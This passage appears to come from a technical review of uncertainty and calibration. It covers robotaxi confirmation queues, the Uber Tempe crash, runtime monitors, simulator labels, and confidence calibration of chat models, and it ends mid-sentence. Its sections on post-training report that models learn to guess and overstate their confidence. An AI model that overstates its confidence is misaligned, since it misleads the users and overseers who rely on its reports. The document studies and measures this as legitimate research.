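During a power cut, each moving car also crosses six dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one in ten of them. It now makes 1.1 requests an hour instead of 0.5, so the fleet makes 1,100 and the workers fall behind. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue grows until the cars still moving make only 600 an hour. If $Q$ cars are waiting,

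$$(1000 - Q) \times 1.1 = 600, \qquad Q \approx 455.$$

Nearly half the fleet is standing still. The workers clear 600 requests an hour, so each car waits about 45 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. If the cars requested help at one dark signal in 20, 250 cars would be waiting about 25 minutes each. At one in 100, the queue would almost disappear. Hiring nine more workers would also prevent the long waits, but on a normal day more than half of the 19 would be idle.

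Staffing for an average day works when cars are uncertain at different times, but a power cut makes them all uncertain about the same thing at once. It also changes the penalty for abstaining. Chow's rule assumes that this penalty is known beforehand, but here the penalty for one car depends on how many others are already waiting, which the car can't observe from an intersection.

An out-of-distribution detector on each car would probably not have helped. A single dark traffic signal was a familiar input with a planned response, but the number of dark signals across the city was unusual. Waymo's control centre was better placed than any car to notice that. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars.

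Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". The company says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious. Fewer checks would shorten the queue, but dropping them is safe only if the cars' plans were nearly always right. Each check gives Waymo a kind of label for judging this, because a person looked at the scene and approved or rejected the car's plan. In its account, the company doesn't report how often the workers rejected one.

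### The changing classifications in Tempe

Uber's software in Tempe also produced signs of uncertainty, but it was not designed to slow the car in response. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars was driving itself at about 44 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was inside its ODD because it was on a mapped route, the road was dry and lit, and it was within the speed limit. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction of how the software classified the woman.

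| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
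| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's software detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Without those positions it had no speed for her, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Her successive positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

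When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. By then even the hardest braking the design allowed could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car struck the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

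Earlier braking could have prevented the crash. The design allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. With those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A monitor that braked at the third change of classification would have acted at least 2.7 seconds before impact, in time to stop, without needing a label or any knowledge of what the object was.

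That rule is easy to propose in hindsight, but it would also make the car brake for some bushes and plastic bags whose classification keeps changing, and we can't tell from one crash how often that would happen. Uber's pause was meant to deal with false alarms, and the operator was there to catch whatever the system missed. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor and criticised the company for removing the second operator from each car.

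In the Tempe crash, there was a person in the car, but the software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Waymo's cars sent requests for help while standing still, which is far safer, but there weren't enough people to answer them.

### Monitors in moving vehicles

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside a vehicle's main system and looks for signs that the main system should not be trusted. It can check sensor data, the network's internal values and outputs, or the planned route. When the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle may call for human help or switch to a simpler, safer behaviour, such as slowing down.

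Hodge and colleagues reviewed out-of-distribution detectors used as monitors. Some detectors use the main network's own outputs or features, which saves computing time but makes their performance depend on the network's. Others are separate models, which need more computation but can give a more independent warning and can also learn to catch errors on familiar inputs.

An ordinary segmentation network sorts the pixels of a road scene into known classes such as road and car, and often assigns one of these with high confidence to an object that belongs to none of them. To find such objects, anomaly detectors commonly score every pixel by how unlike the known classes it looks. Road-anomaly benchmarks test these detectors on street photographs in which people have outlined the unexpected object. The benchmarks measure whether the detector found the object's pixels, not whether the car would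 have avoided the object.

Detection results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the test uses, as they do with photographs of new objects, and Hodge and colleagues do not name a best detector. One study they describe compared several scores computed from trained classifiers and found that none was best across all data sets and models, although the plain softmax score did best overall. Another study reached over 90% accuracy on new objects similar to the familiar ones, but it gave a vision-language model the names of the new classes, which is impossible for unexpected objects.

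The review also criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and judges 99% of them correctly makes an error about every ten seconds. If most of these errors are isolated false alarms, requiring five flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would remove nearly all of them, but it would also delay every real alarm by almost half a second, or about nine metres at 45 mph. The rule works less well when errors come in runs, which is likely because consecutive frames look alike and a monitor that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next.

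Hodge and colleagues argue that for safety, a detector that misses few unfamiliar inputs matters more than one with a high AUROC. But they warn that too many false alarms would slow the system down and make operators distrust it. They recommend setting targets for both kinds of error before development begins, instead of just asking for a "robust" detector.

Some alarms about real novelty are also useless. The review gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its network may become very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. An ideal monitor would ignore the ceiling but react to an unfamiliar obstacle on the floor. To build one, engineers have to know which features matter.

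Detectors in cars and robots must also run quickly. Few of the papers in the review report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the worst case, which matters most when a car has two seconds to stop. Speed is a particular problem for ensembles, since five networks need about five times the computation of one. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) describes a similar limit in a robot navigation system, where the developers removed one of the vision networks they had used in simulation because it was too slow for the physical robots.

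### Labels from a simulator

Setting a monitor's threshold requires examples of failure, which are rare on real roads and dangerous to collect there. A simulator can supply them instead. It places every obstacle itself, so each image comes with the exact right answer, and it can produce snow or darkness on demand.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a now-completed programme on systems that can assess their own abilities. DARPA's *CAML* page describes the goal as systems that can identify what they have learned, the conditions in which they learned it, the strategies they use for a task and the situations in which those strategies work. An operator could then use this information to decide how much freedom to give a machine on a particular day.

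*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes work from the defence company BAE Systems on a network that estimated the distance from a simulated car to obstacles. Any obstacle within 8 metres called for an evasive manoeuvre. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

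A second model then learned which conditions went with good and bad performance, and grouped the network's internal activation patterns into what the researchers call strategies. If the network uses a sunny-scene strategy in the dark instead of its usual one for darkness, something is probably wrong. The second model can also check a requirement such as "when sunny, 99% of obstacles must be detected in time to avoid them", and suggest an alternative action when the network seems likely to fail to meet it. It thus derives limits like those of an ODD from measured performance rather than from what the designers expected.

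The researchers report that the system identified the relevant conditions with more than 95% coverage and predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time. Its "fidelity", which they measured with the Brier score, was 80% with a simple summary of the conditions and 99% with the full description.

The fidelity figures are hard to interpret without the network's success rate, which the short paper doesn't give. Fidelity is presumably 1 minus the Brier score. If so, 80% fidelity is a Brier score of 0.20, only a little better than the 0.25 that comes from predicting 50% every time. If the network met its target in 99% of cases, a model could reach 99% fidelity by always predicting 99%, regardless of the conditions. All the figures also come from the developers' own tests in simulation, which cover only the conditions somebody thought to simulate.

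*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether calibration learned in simulation holds in reality. The researchers used two networks from a search-and-rescue robot, realistic computer images of a disaster-training arena, and photographs of the physical arena. They fitted corrections such as temperature scaling on the simulated images and applied them unchanged to the photographs. The table shows the results for temperature scaling.

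| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier, simulated | 60.4% | 0.385 | 0.055 |
| Terrain classifier, real | 58.1% | 0.403 | 0.067 |
| Segmentation network, simulated | 54.0% | 0.448 | 0.201 |
| Segmentation network, real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 0.642 |

The correction worked for the terrain classifier, which sorts small patches of an image into ground, grass, gravel and wood. Before correction, its average confidence was about 0.98 or 0.99 on both kinds of image, while its accuracy was about 60%. This overconfidence came mostly from the network's design, so lowering its confidence to about 0.6 was roughly right for both.

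The segmentation network appeared far better on real photographs than in simulation because it labelled fewer pixels, 1% compared with 6%. The accuracy figure counts only the labelled pixels that showed grass, gravel or wood. These were easy cases, and the network's high confidence in them was justified. The correction learned in simulation cut that confidence to an average of about 0.34, although 98.5% of the answers were right. An operator who saw only the original accuracy and ECE would think the network excellent, even though the robot had no label for 99% of the scene. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the labelled share of the scene alongside accuracy and calibration.

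Novelty detection could not have predicted which calibration correction would fail. A simple classifier using only the average and spread of an image's colours distinguished simulated images from real ones with an AUROC of 0.999. The photographs were unfamiliar by that test, but one network's correction still worked on them, while the other's made its calibration much worse.

The developers of the robot navigation system also found that confidence settings from simulation didn't suit real cameras. Motion blur and sensor distortion made the robots miss objects as prominent as wheelie bins. Because the developers knew the bins were there, they could tell that the robots had missed them, and they lowered the confidence thresholds after initial tests.

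The rescue study is small, with test sets of 52 simulated and 72 real images from a single arena. When the researchers accounted for similarity between patches of the same image, the rise in the terrain classifier's ECE from 0.385 to 0.403 was no longer statistically significant. The simulation also copied the arena where they took the photographs, so a real disaster site would probably be a harder test.

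They also tried conformal prediction on the terrain classifier. The standard method returned all five possible outputs for every patch, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless to the robot. A version that adjusts its tolerance after each answer returned an average of 3.5 outputs per set. On the photographs, its sets contained the right class 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. This version needs a label after every answer. In the test, the labels came from people who had outlined the terrain in the photographs by hand, but a robot in a building that has just collapsed would not have them.

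## Chat models that state their confidence

Labels are much easier to get for a chat model than for a robot in a collapsed building, because a chat model can answer thousands of exam questions with known answers. Most research on the calibration of chat models therefore uses multiple-choice tests, with the answer key as ground truth. A chat model can also state its confidence in words, which gives researchers a second kind of confidence to check.

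### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. To measure token-based confidence, a researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose A gets 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.04 and D 0.01. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that aren't answers, so the researcher divides A's 0.60 by the letters' total of 0.80 and gets a confidence of 0.75 in A.

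Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked. The model generates "75%" like any other text, so the number need not match the token probabilities of its answer. But stated confidence is available from any chat model, including commercial ones whose makers don't release token probabilities. It also works for free-form answers, where token probabilities are hard to interpret because the model divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and many other ways to say the same thing.

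Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that if the reasoning already names C as the answer, the token "C" is very likely to follow. Its probability then measures how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. In their tests of GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

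### How later training can undo calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checkers approve of. The result is often called an instruct model.

The first stage minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. Suppose the training text contains many similar questions, and the answer the model favours is right for 70% of them. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95, its average log loss is 0.93. At 0.70 the loss is 0.61, so training pushes the probability down towards the true frequency.

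Image networks also minimised log loss and still became overconfident, but they were trained on the same labelled images many times. A base model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has less chance to memorise the answers. The argument still applies only to questions that resemble the training text.

Post-training often uses a different objective. Suppose a model answers A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, and that A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

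$$0.7x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.3 + 0.4x,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Stated confidence may rise for another reason, which Michael and colleagues mention: if the people who rate answers prefer an assured tone, training on their ratings may teach the model to report more confidence.

OpenAI observed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that post-training can harm the calibration of token probabilities. *Calibration without Ground Truth* finds the same pattern in three current pairs of base and instruct models, each with about eight billion parameters. It tests them on MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with faulty questions removed by hand, and CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge.

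| Model and test | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | ECE, base | ECE, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 77.2% | 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 83.2% | 82.8% | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| LLaMA-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 65.4% | 70.9% | 0.021 | 0.253 |
| LLaMA-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 71.3% | 78.3% | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 75.7% | 80.3% | 0.053 | 0.166 |
| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 75.4% | 0.135 | 0.169 |

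The instruct model had the higher calibration error in every row. But the base models answered immediately, while the instruct models wrote out their reasoning before the researchers measured the probability of the answer letter. Part of the gap may therefore come from the instruct models repeating conclusions they had already written. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of post-training.

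### A test written to measure confidence

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models for stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions, repeating the test three times. ffrench-Constant wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they can't end up in training data. A quarter of the questions involve imagining how objects move, a quarter are exact calculations, and a quarter ask for particular words in well-known texts. The rest concern facts that hardly anyone could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers computed the answers to the calculations and checked the others against primary sources, but outsiders can't audit this answer key.

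The prompt asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. The table shows some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the accuracy, is the Brier score each model would have got if it had stated its own overall accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
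| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. But random guessing is an unfair comparison for a model that is right more than half the time. In Murphy's decomposition, the uncertainty term is 0.1875 for someone who is right 25% of the time and 0.24 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so the random guesser starts with an advantage.

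The last column is a better comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was informative, although its score was worse than the random guesser's. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than it would have done by stating the same confidence for every answer. It stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and these figures were only weakly related to which answers were right. Both Gemini 2.5 models in the test did better, although they are older.

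The paper reports that two models beat the human, but their lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between their own runs (0.006 and 0.012). The comparison also used only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort, so more reasoning had no clear benefit beyond the standard setting.

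Some models refused to quote from copyrighted books. The researchers treated each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so a model's score can partly reflect its maker's copyright policy.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Average overconfidence depends on which questions researchers choose. In a preregistered study of 11 models from 2025 or earlier, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They tended to be underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading passages, where most of them did well.

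Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does. Someone who states 80% confidence in every answer is overconfident on questions they get right 60% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 95% of the time. A test with more easy questions would have shown less overconfidence, or none.

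The test sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, which varies the difficulty and little else. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The ground truth is a probability instead of an outcome, and comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables.

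Suppose, with invented figures, that 16% of 90-year-old men die before turning 91, that 18% of the survivors die during the next year, and that 20% of those still alive die during the year after that. A guess of 91 with a one-year margin covers deaths at 90, 91 and 92, so its probability is

$$0.16 + 0.84 \times 0.18 + 0.84 \times 0.82 \times 0.20 = 0.45.$$

If mortality tables give an answer a 45% chance of being right, a model that states 60% is overconfident by 15 points. A researcher can show this with one question, without counting how often similar answers prove right. The 45% figure is based on the assumption that death rates stay as they were in 2022.

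With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The researchers measured how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty as a slope, where 0 means that confidence follows the true probability and 1 means that it doesn't respond to difficulty.

Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it was about equally confident whether the margin was one year or 20. The average slope was 0.73 for the six models without extended reasoning and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models also had a lower average ECE, at 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two groups guessed ages almost equally well, so they differed mainly in how well they judged their guesses.

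The results for the LSAT puzzles are less reliable. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230. If the models failed to finish the hardest puzzles, the study may understate how overconfident they are on such questions.

### Confident errors and faulty grading

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to office work. Sánchez's company, Toryx, wrote a folder of fictional filings, memos and minutes, along with 41 questions and their correct answers. For example, a question might require finding which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date and whether it allowed a purchase. Six models from six companies searched the folder with software tools and gave each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. They answered every question three times with only the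 relevant documents in the folder, and three times with irrelevant ones added.

The table covers the answers that each model gave with a confidence of at least 90 when the folder contained everything.

| Model | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
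| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4% | 78.2% |

Sánchez concludes that users can't trust the confidence that models state. But at this level, the stated confidence of Qwen, GLM and Fable was within five points of their accuracy, while the other three models were overconfident by 17 to 19 points.

He also reports that the models had stated at least 80% confidence for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, or 72%. That share alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model can also make most of its errors at high confidence. If it gives 900 answers at 95% and 100 answers at 70%, it makes 45 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, so 60% of its errors come with 95% confidence. A fairer test compares the number of errors with the number that the stated confidence implies. The six models gave 659 answers with at least 80% confidence,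 and their stated probabilities imply about 35 errors among them, but the grading program counted 120.

Some of those errors were the grader's. It could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the answer key had "$8.4 million", and Sánchez later found that two of the 41 questions were inconsistent with their documents. When an automated system rescored the answers more leniently, the share of wrong answers that were confident fell from 72% to about 50%.

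Only 47 of the original wrong answers came with a confidence below 80. If the rescoring only changed wrong marks to right ones, at most about 47 confident errors remain, not far above the 35 implied. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Sánchez reviewed 34 of the rescored answers without knowing which model had given them and judged four of the changes too lenient. Even so, much of the apparent overconfidence may come from the grading. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers will make a model that is right 99% of the time look right only 94% of the time.

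### Rewarding an honest probability

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that most tests reward guessing, because a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess.

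Their remedy is to announce a threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer costs four points. This is Chow's rule expressed as a marking scheme.

Grading answers only as right or wrong doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. It doesn't directly reward overstated confidence either, because a model could guess and add that it is 20% sure without losing any points.

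Damani and colleagues include the number in the reward, in a method called RLCR that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe and test. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $c$. An automatic checker compares the answer with the known solution and sets $z$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

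$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the expected reward.

The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get the best possible reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% would average −0.21. With both terms, the deliberately wrong answer still gets 0, but the 70% answer averages 0.49.

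This kind of training requires a label for every reward, so it suits mathematics and other subjects where a program can check answers. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on mathematics problems, its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had lowered its typical confidence without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

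Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence values the model tended to state before training. In the three models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a value that the model rarely states has little effect on training. The researchers prove that training pushes the model towards a given value in proportion to how often the model already states it.

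Suppose the right confidence for a question is 0.4, but the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.4 in the other 1%. The training signal in favour of 0.4 is then only 1/25 as strong as it would be if the model stated both values equally often.

They therefore add a round of ordinary training beforehand, called CalibSFT, to teach the model to use the whole scale. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate for that question and the response's label, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so each right response gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. Wang and colleagues report that this step improved both calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

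### Correcting one model with another

Many organisations lack labels for their own questions and cannot retrain a model. If base models are better calibrated, they might help to correct instruct models without labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* calls the strong but miscalibrated model the primary and the weaker but calibrated model the reference. It illustrates the method with two forecasts of whether an investment will double in value.

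The primary gives a probability of 10% for half of the cases, group A, and 70% for the other half, group B. The reference always gives 50%. They can't both be calibrated, because 40% of the investments would have to double for the primary to be calibrated, and 50% for the reference. If the reference is calibrated, the true rates in the two groups, $a$ and $b$, must average 0.5, so $a + b = 1$.

Many pairs of rates satisfy that equation. The method picks the pair closest to the primary's forecasts, measured here by squared distance. This step, called a projection, raises each forecast by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. The table compares Brier scores for three pairs of true rates that the reference allows.

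| True rates in A and B | Brier, 10% and 70% | Brier, 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The method guarantees a better score but doesn't guarantee calibration. The score improves by 0.01 in every row, but the new forecasts are calibrated only in the first row and are still very bad in the last.

The general theorem uses the idea of mutual calibration. Two models are mutually calibrated if some set of outcomes, consistent with the forecasts they actually made, would make both of them calibrated. Let $Q_1$ be the primary's forecast, $h^*(Q_1)$ the projected one, $Y$ the outcome and $\ell$ the loss. For every possible truth under which the reference is calibrated,

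$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(Q_1, Y) - \mathbb{E}\,\ell(h^*(Q_1), Y) \;\ge\; \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the distance from the primary to the nearest forecasts compatible with the reference. It is positive if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. When they are, no fixed rule for adjusting the primary's forecasts can promise to improve them.

The proof resembles Pythagoras' theorem. The set of compatible forecasts contains the true rates and is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Moving a forecast from outside the set to the nearest point in it therefore brings the forecast closer to every point in the set, including the true rates.

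The theorem requires a perfectly calibrated reference and a finite number of possible outcomes and forecasts. The loss must be a proper scoring rule that satisfies some smoothness conditions. The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows how often each pair of forecasts occurs, which in practice means estimating this from unlabelled questions.

### Results on three model families

*Calibration without Ground Truth* tests the method on the three pairs of models above, with the base model as the reference and the instruct model as the primary. The researchers rounded confidence to steps of 0.01 and fitted the correction on 1,531 questions from MMLU-Redux and 9,741 from CommonsenseQA, without using the correct answers. They then evaluated it on separate test questions, using the answer keys as ground truth. Once the correction is fitted, the instruct model can run without the base model.

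They compared the method with temperature scaling, which used the correct answers to the fitting questions, and with Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), a label-free method that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2025. DACA chooses a temperature that brings the instruct model's probabilities close to the base model's. It uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer, because on other questions the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. The table gives the ECE after each correction.

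| Model and test | Temperature scaling, with labels | DACA | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA-3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| LLaMA-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Ministral-3, MMLU-Redux | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Ministral-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

Projection lowered the instruct model's ECE by more than 40% in every row and left accuracy almost unchanged. Its ECE was lower than that of temperature scaling in three of the six rows, even though temperature scaling used labels. DACA has no worst-case guarantee, but it had the better Brier score in four of the six rows.

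The LLaMA results were the weakest, even though the LLaMA base model had the lowest ECE of the three references on both tests. The researchers explain that this base model provided less information because it gave low confidence to an unusually large share of its answers. A calibrated reference can be as uninformative as a forecaster who says 40% every day, in which case it rules out few possible truths. By contrast, Ministral's base model was poorly calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.135, but projection still reduced the instruct model's error to 0.057. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, because its main condition fails there.

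BaseCal, which Tan and colleagues published in 2026, also relies on the base model. One version runs the base model on the post-trained model's answers to score them. Another converts the post-trained model's internal activations into a form from which the base model's output layer can compute a confidence, but makers of commercial models rarely give access to those activations. Projection needs only the forecasts, but the calculation grows with the number of possible answers, so the researchers warn that it may be infeasible for open-ended questions.

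### Checking the reference

In the investment example, the unlabelled forecasts show that the two models disagree, but not which one is wrong. Suppose 10% of the investments in group A and 70% of those in group B double. Then the primary model was perfectly calibrated, and moving its forecasts to 20% and 80% worsens its Brier score by 0.01. Projection improves the score here only if more than 45% of all the investments double.

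The paper extends the theorem to an imperfect reference by subtracting a penalty that grows with the reference's calibration error. This version is so conservative that, in the example, it guarantees an improvement only if the overall rate is within 0.25 percentage points of 50%.

The answer keys supported the researchers' assumption, since the base models had lower calibration errors on these tests. The same may not be true for a hospital's own questions, for example, which can differ greatly from anything in the training text. The researchers therefore suggest using a small labelled sample to check which model is better calibrated.

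However, a reference can pass that check and still make the forecasts worse. Suppose the true rates are 24% in group A and 64% in group B, or 44% overall. The reference's forecast of 50% is off by 6 points, while the primary's forecasts are off by 14 points in one group and 6 in the other, an average of 10. The reference is therefore better calibrated, but projection still raises the Brier score by 0.002 because the overall rate is below 45%.

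An engineer needs a margin of error of about 5 points to be reasonably sure whether the rate is above or below 45% when it might be 40% or 50%. By the standard formula, that takes about 384 labels, which could also be used to fit a temperature to the primary directly.

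## Language models asked questions outside their knowledge or remit

Users can ask a chat model anything, not just questions on topics chosen in advance, as in an exam. Out-of-distribution detection might flag unexpected questions, but it is much harder to say what is new to a language model trained on much of the web than to an image classifier trained on cats and dogs.

### What a language model has already seen

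Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a request falls outside a model's training data. First, each stage of training has its own data, so a request can be familiar from one stage and new to another. For example, a model may have been trained on plenty of code in its first stage but never on following coding instructions in an unusual format. If it then fails, the cause isn't a gap in its knowledge of code. Second, developers often keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't compare a question with it.

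Publishing the training data would only partly help. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) points out that many detectors need statistics such as the average features of the training examples. Computing these over a whole training corpus would take too much computation, and a small sample could easily be biased. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the scoring rule is also part of a language model's distribution. A maths problem may fall within that distribution when a grader checks only the final number, but outside it when the grader checks every step of a proof.

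It is easier to ask about specific limits. Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers:

- A request for advice on antibiotics is outside the assistant's remit, even if the underlying model could answer it well.
- "What did this bank charge for an overdraft in 1994?" has an answer, but the model may never have learnt it.
- "Will my transfer arrive in time?" has no answer until the customer says which transfer and by when.

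Labelling also works differently for each kind of request. The bank decides what its assistant is for, so its staff can label the first kind just by reading the request. To find out whether the model knows the overdraft charge, someone has to look up the charge and compare it with the model's answer. For the question about the transfer, someone has to judge whether it can be answered at all.

### Keeping a service within its remit

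Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a gate that rejects out-of-scope requests before the model starts writing. The language model itself stays unchanged. It processes a request in a stack of layers, and at each layer $\ell$ it represents the last token as a list of numbers, $z_\ell(x)$. The researchers fit a linear classifier to these numbers, using in-scope requests and some examples of out-of-scope ones:

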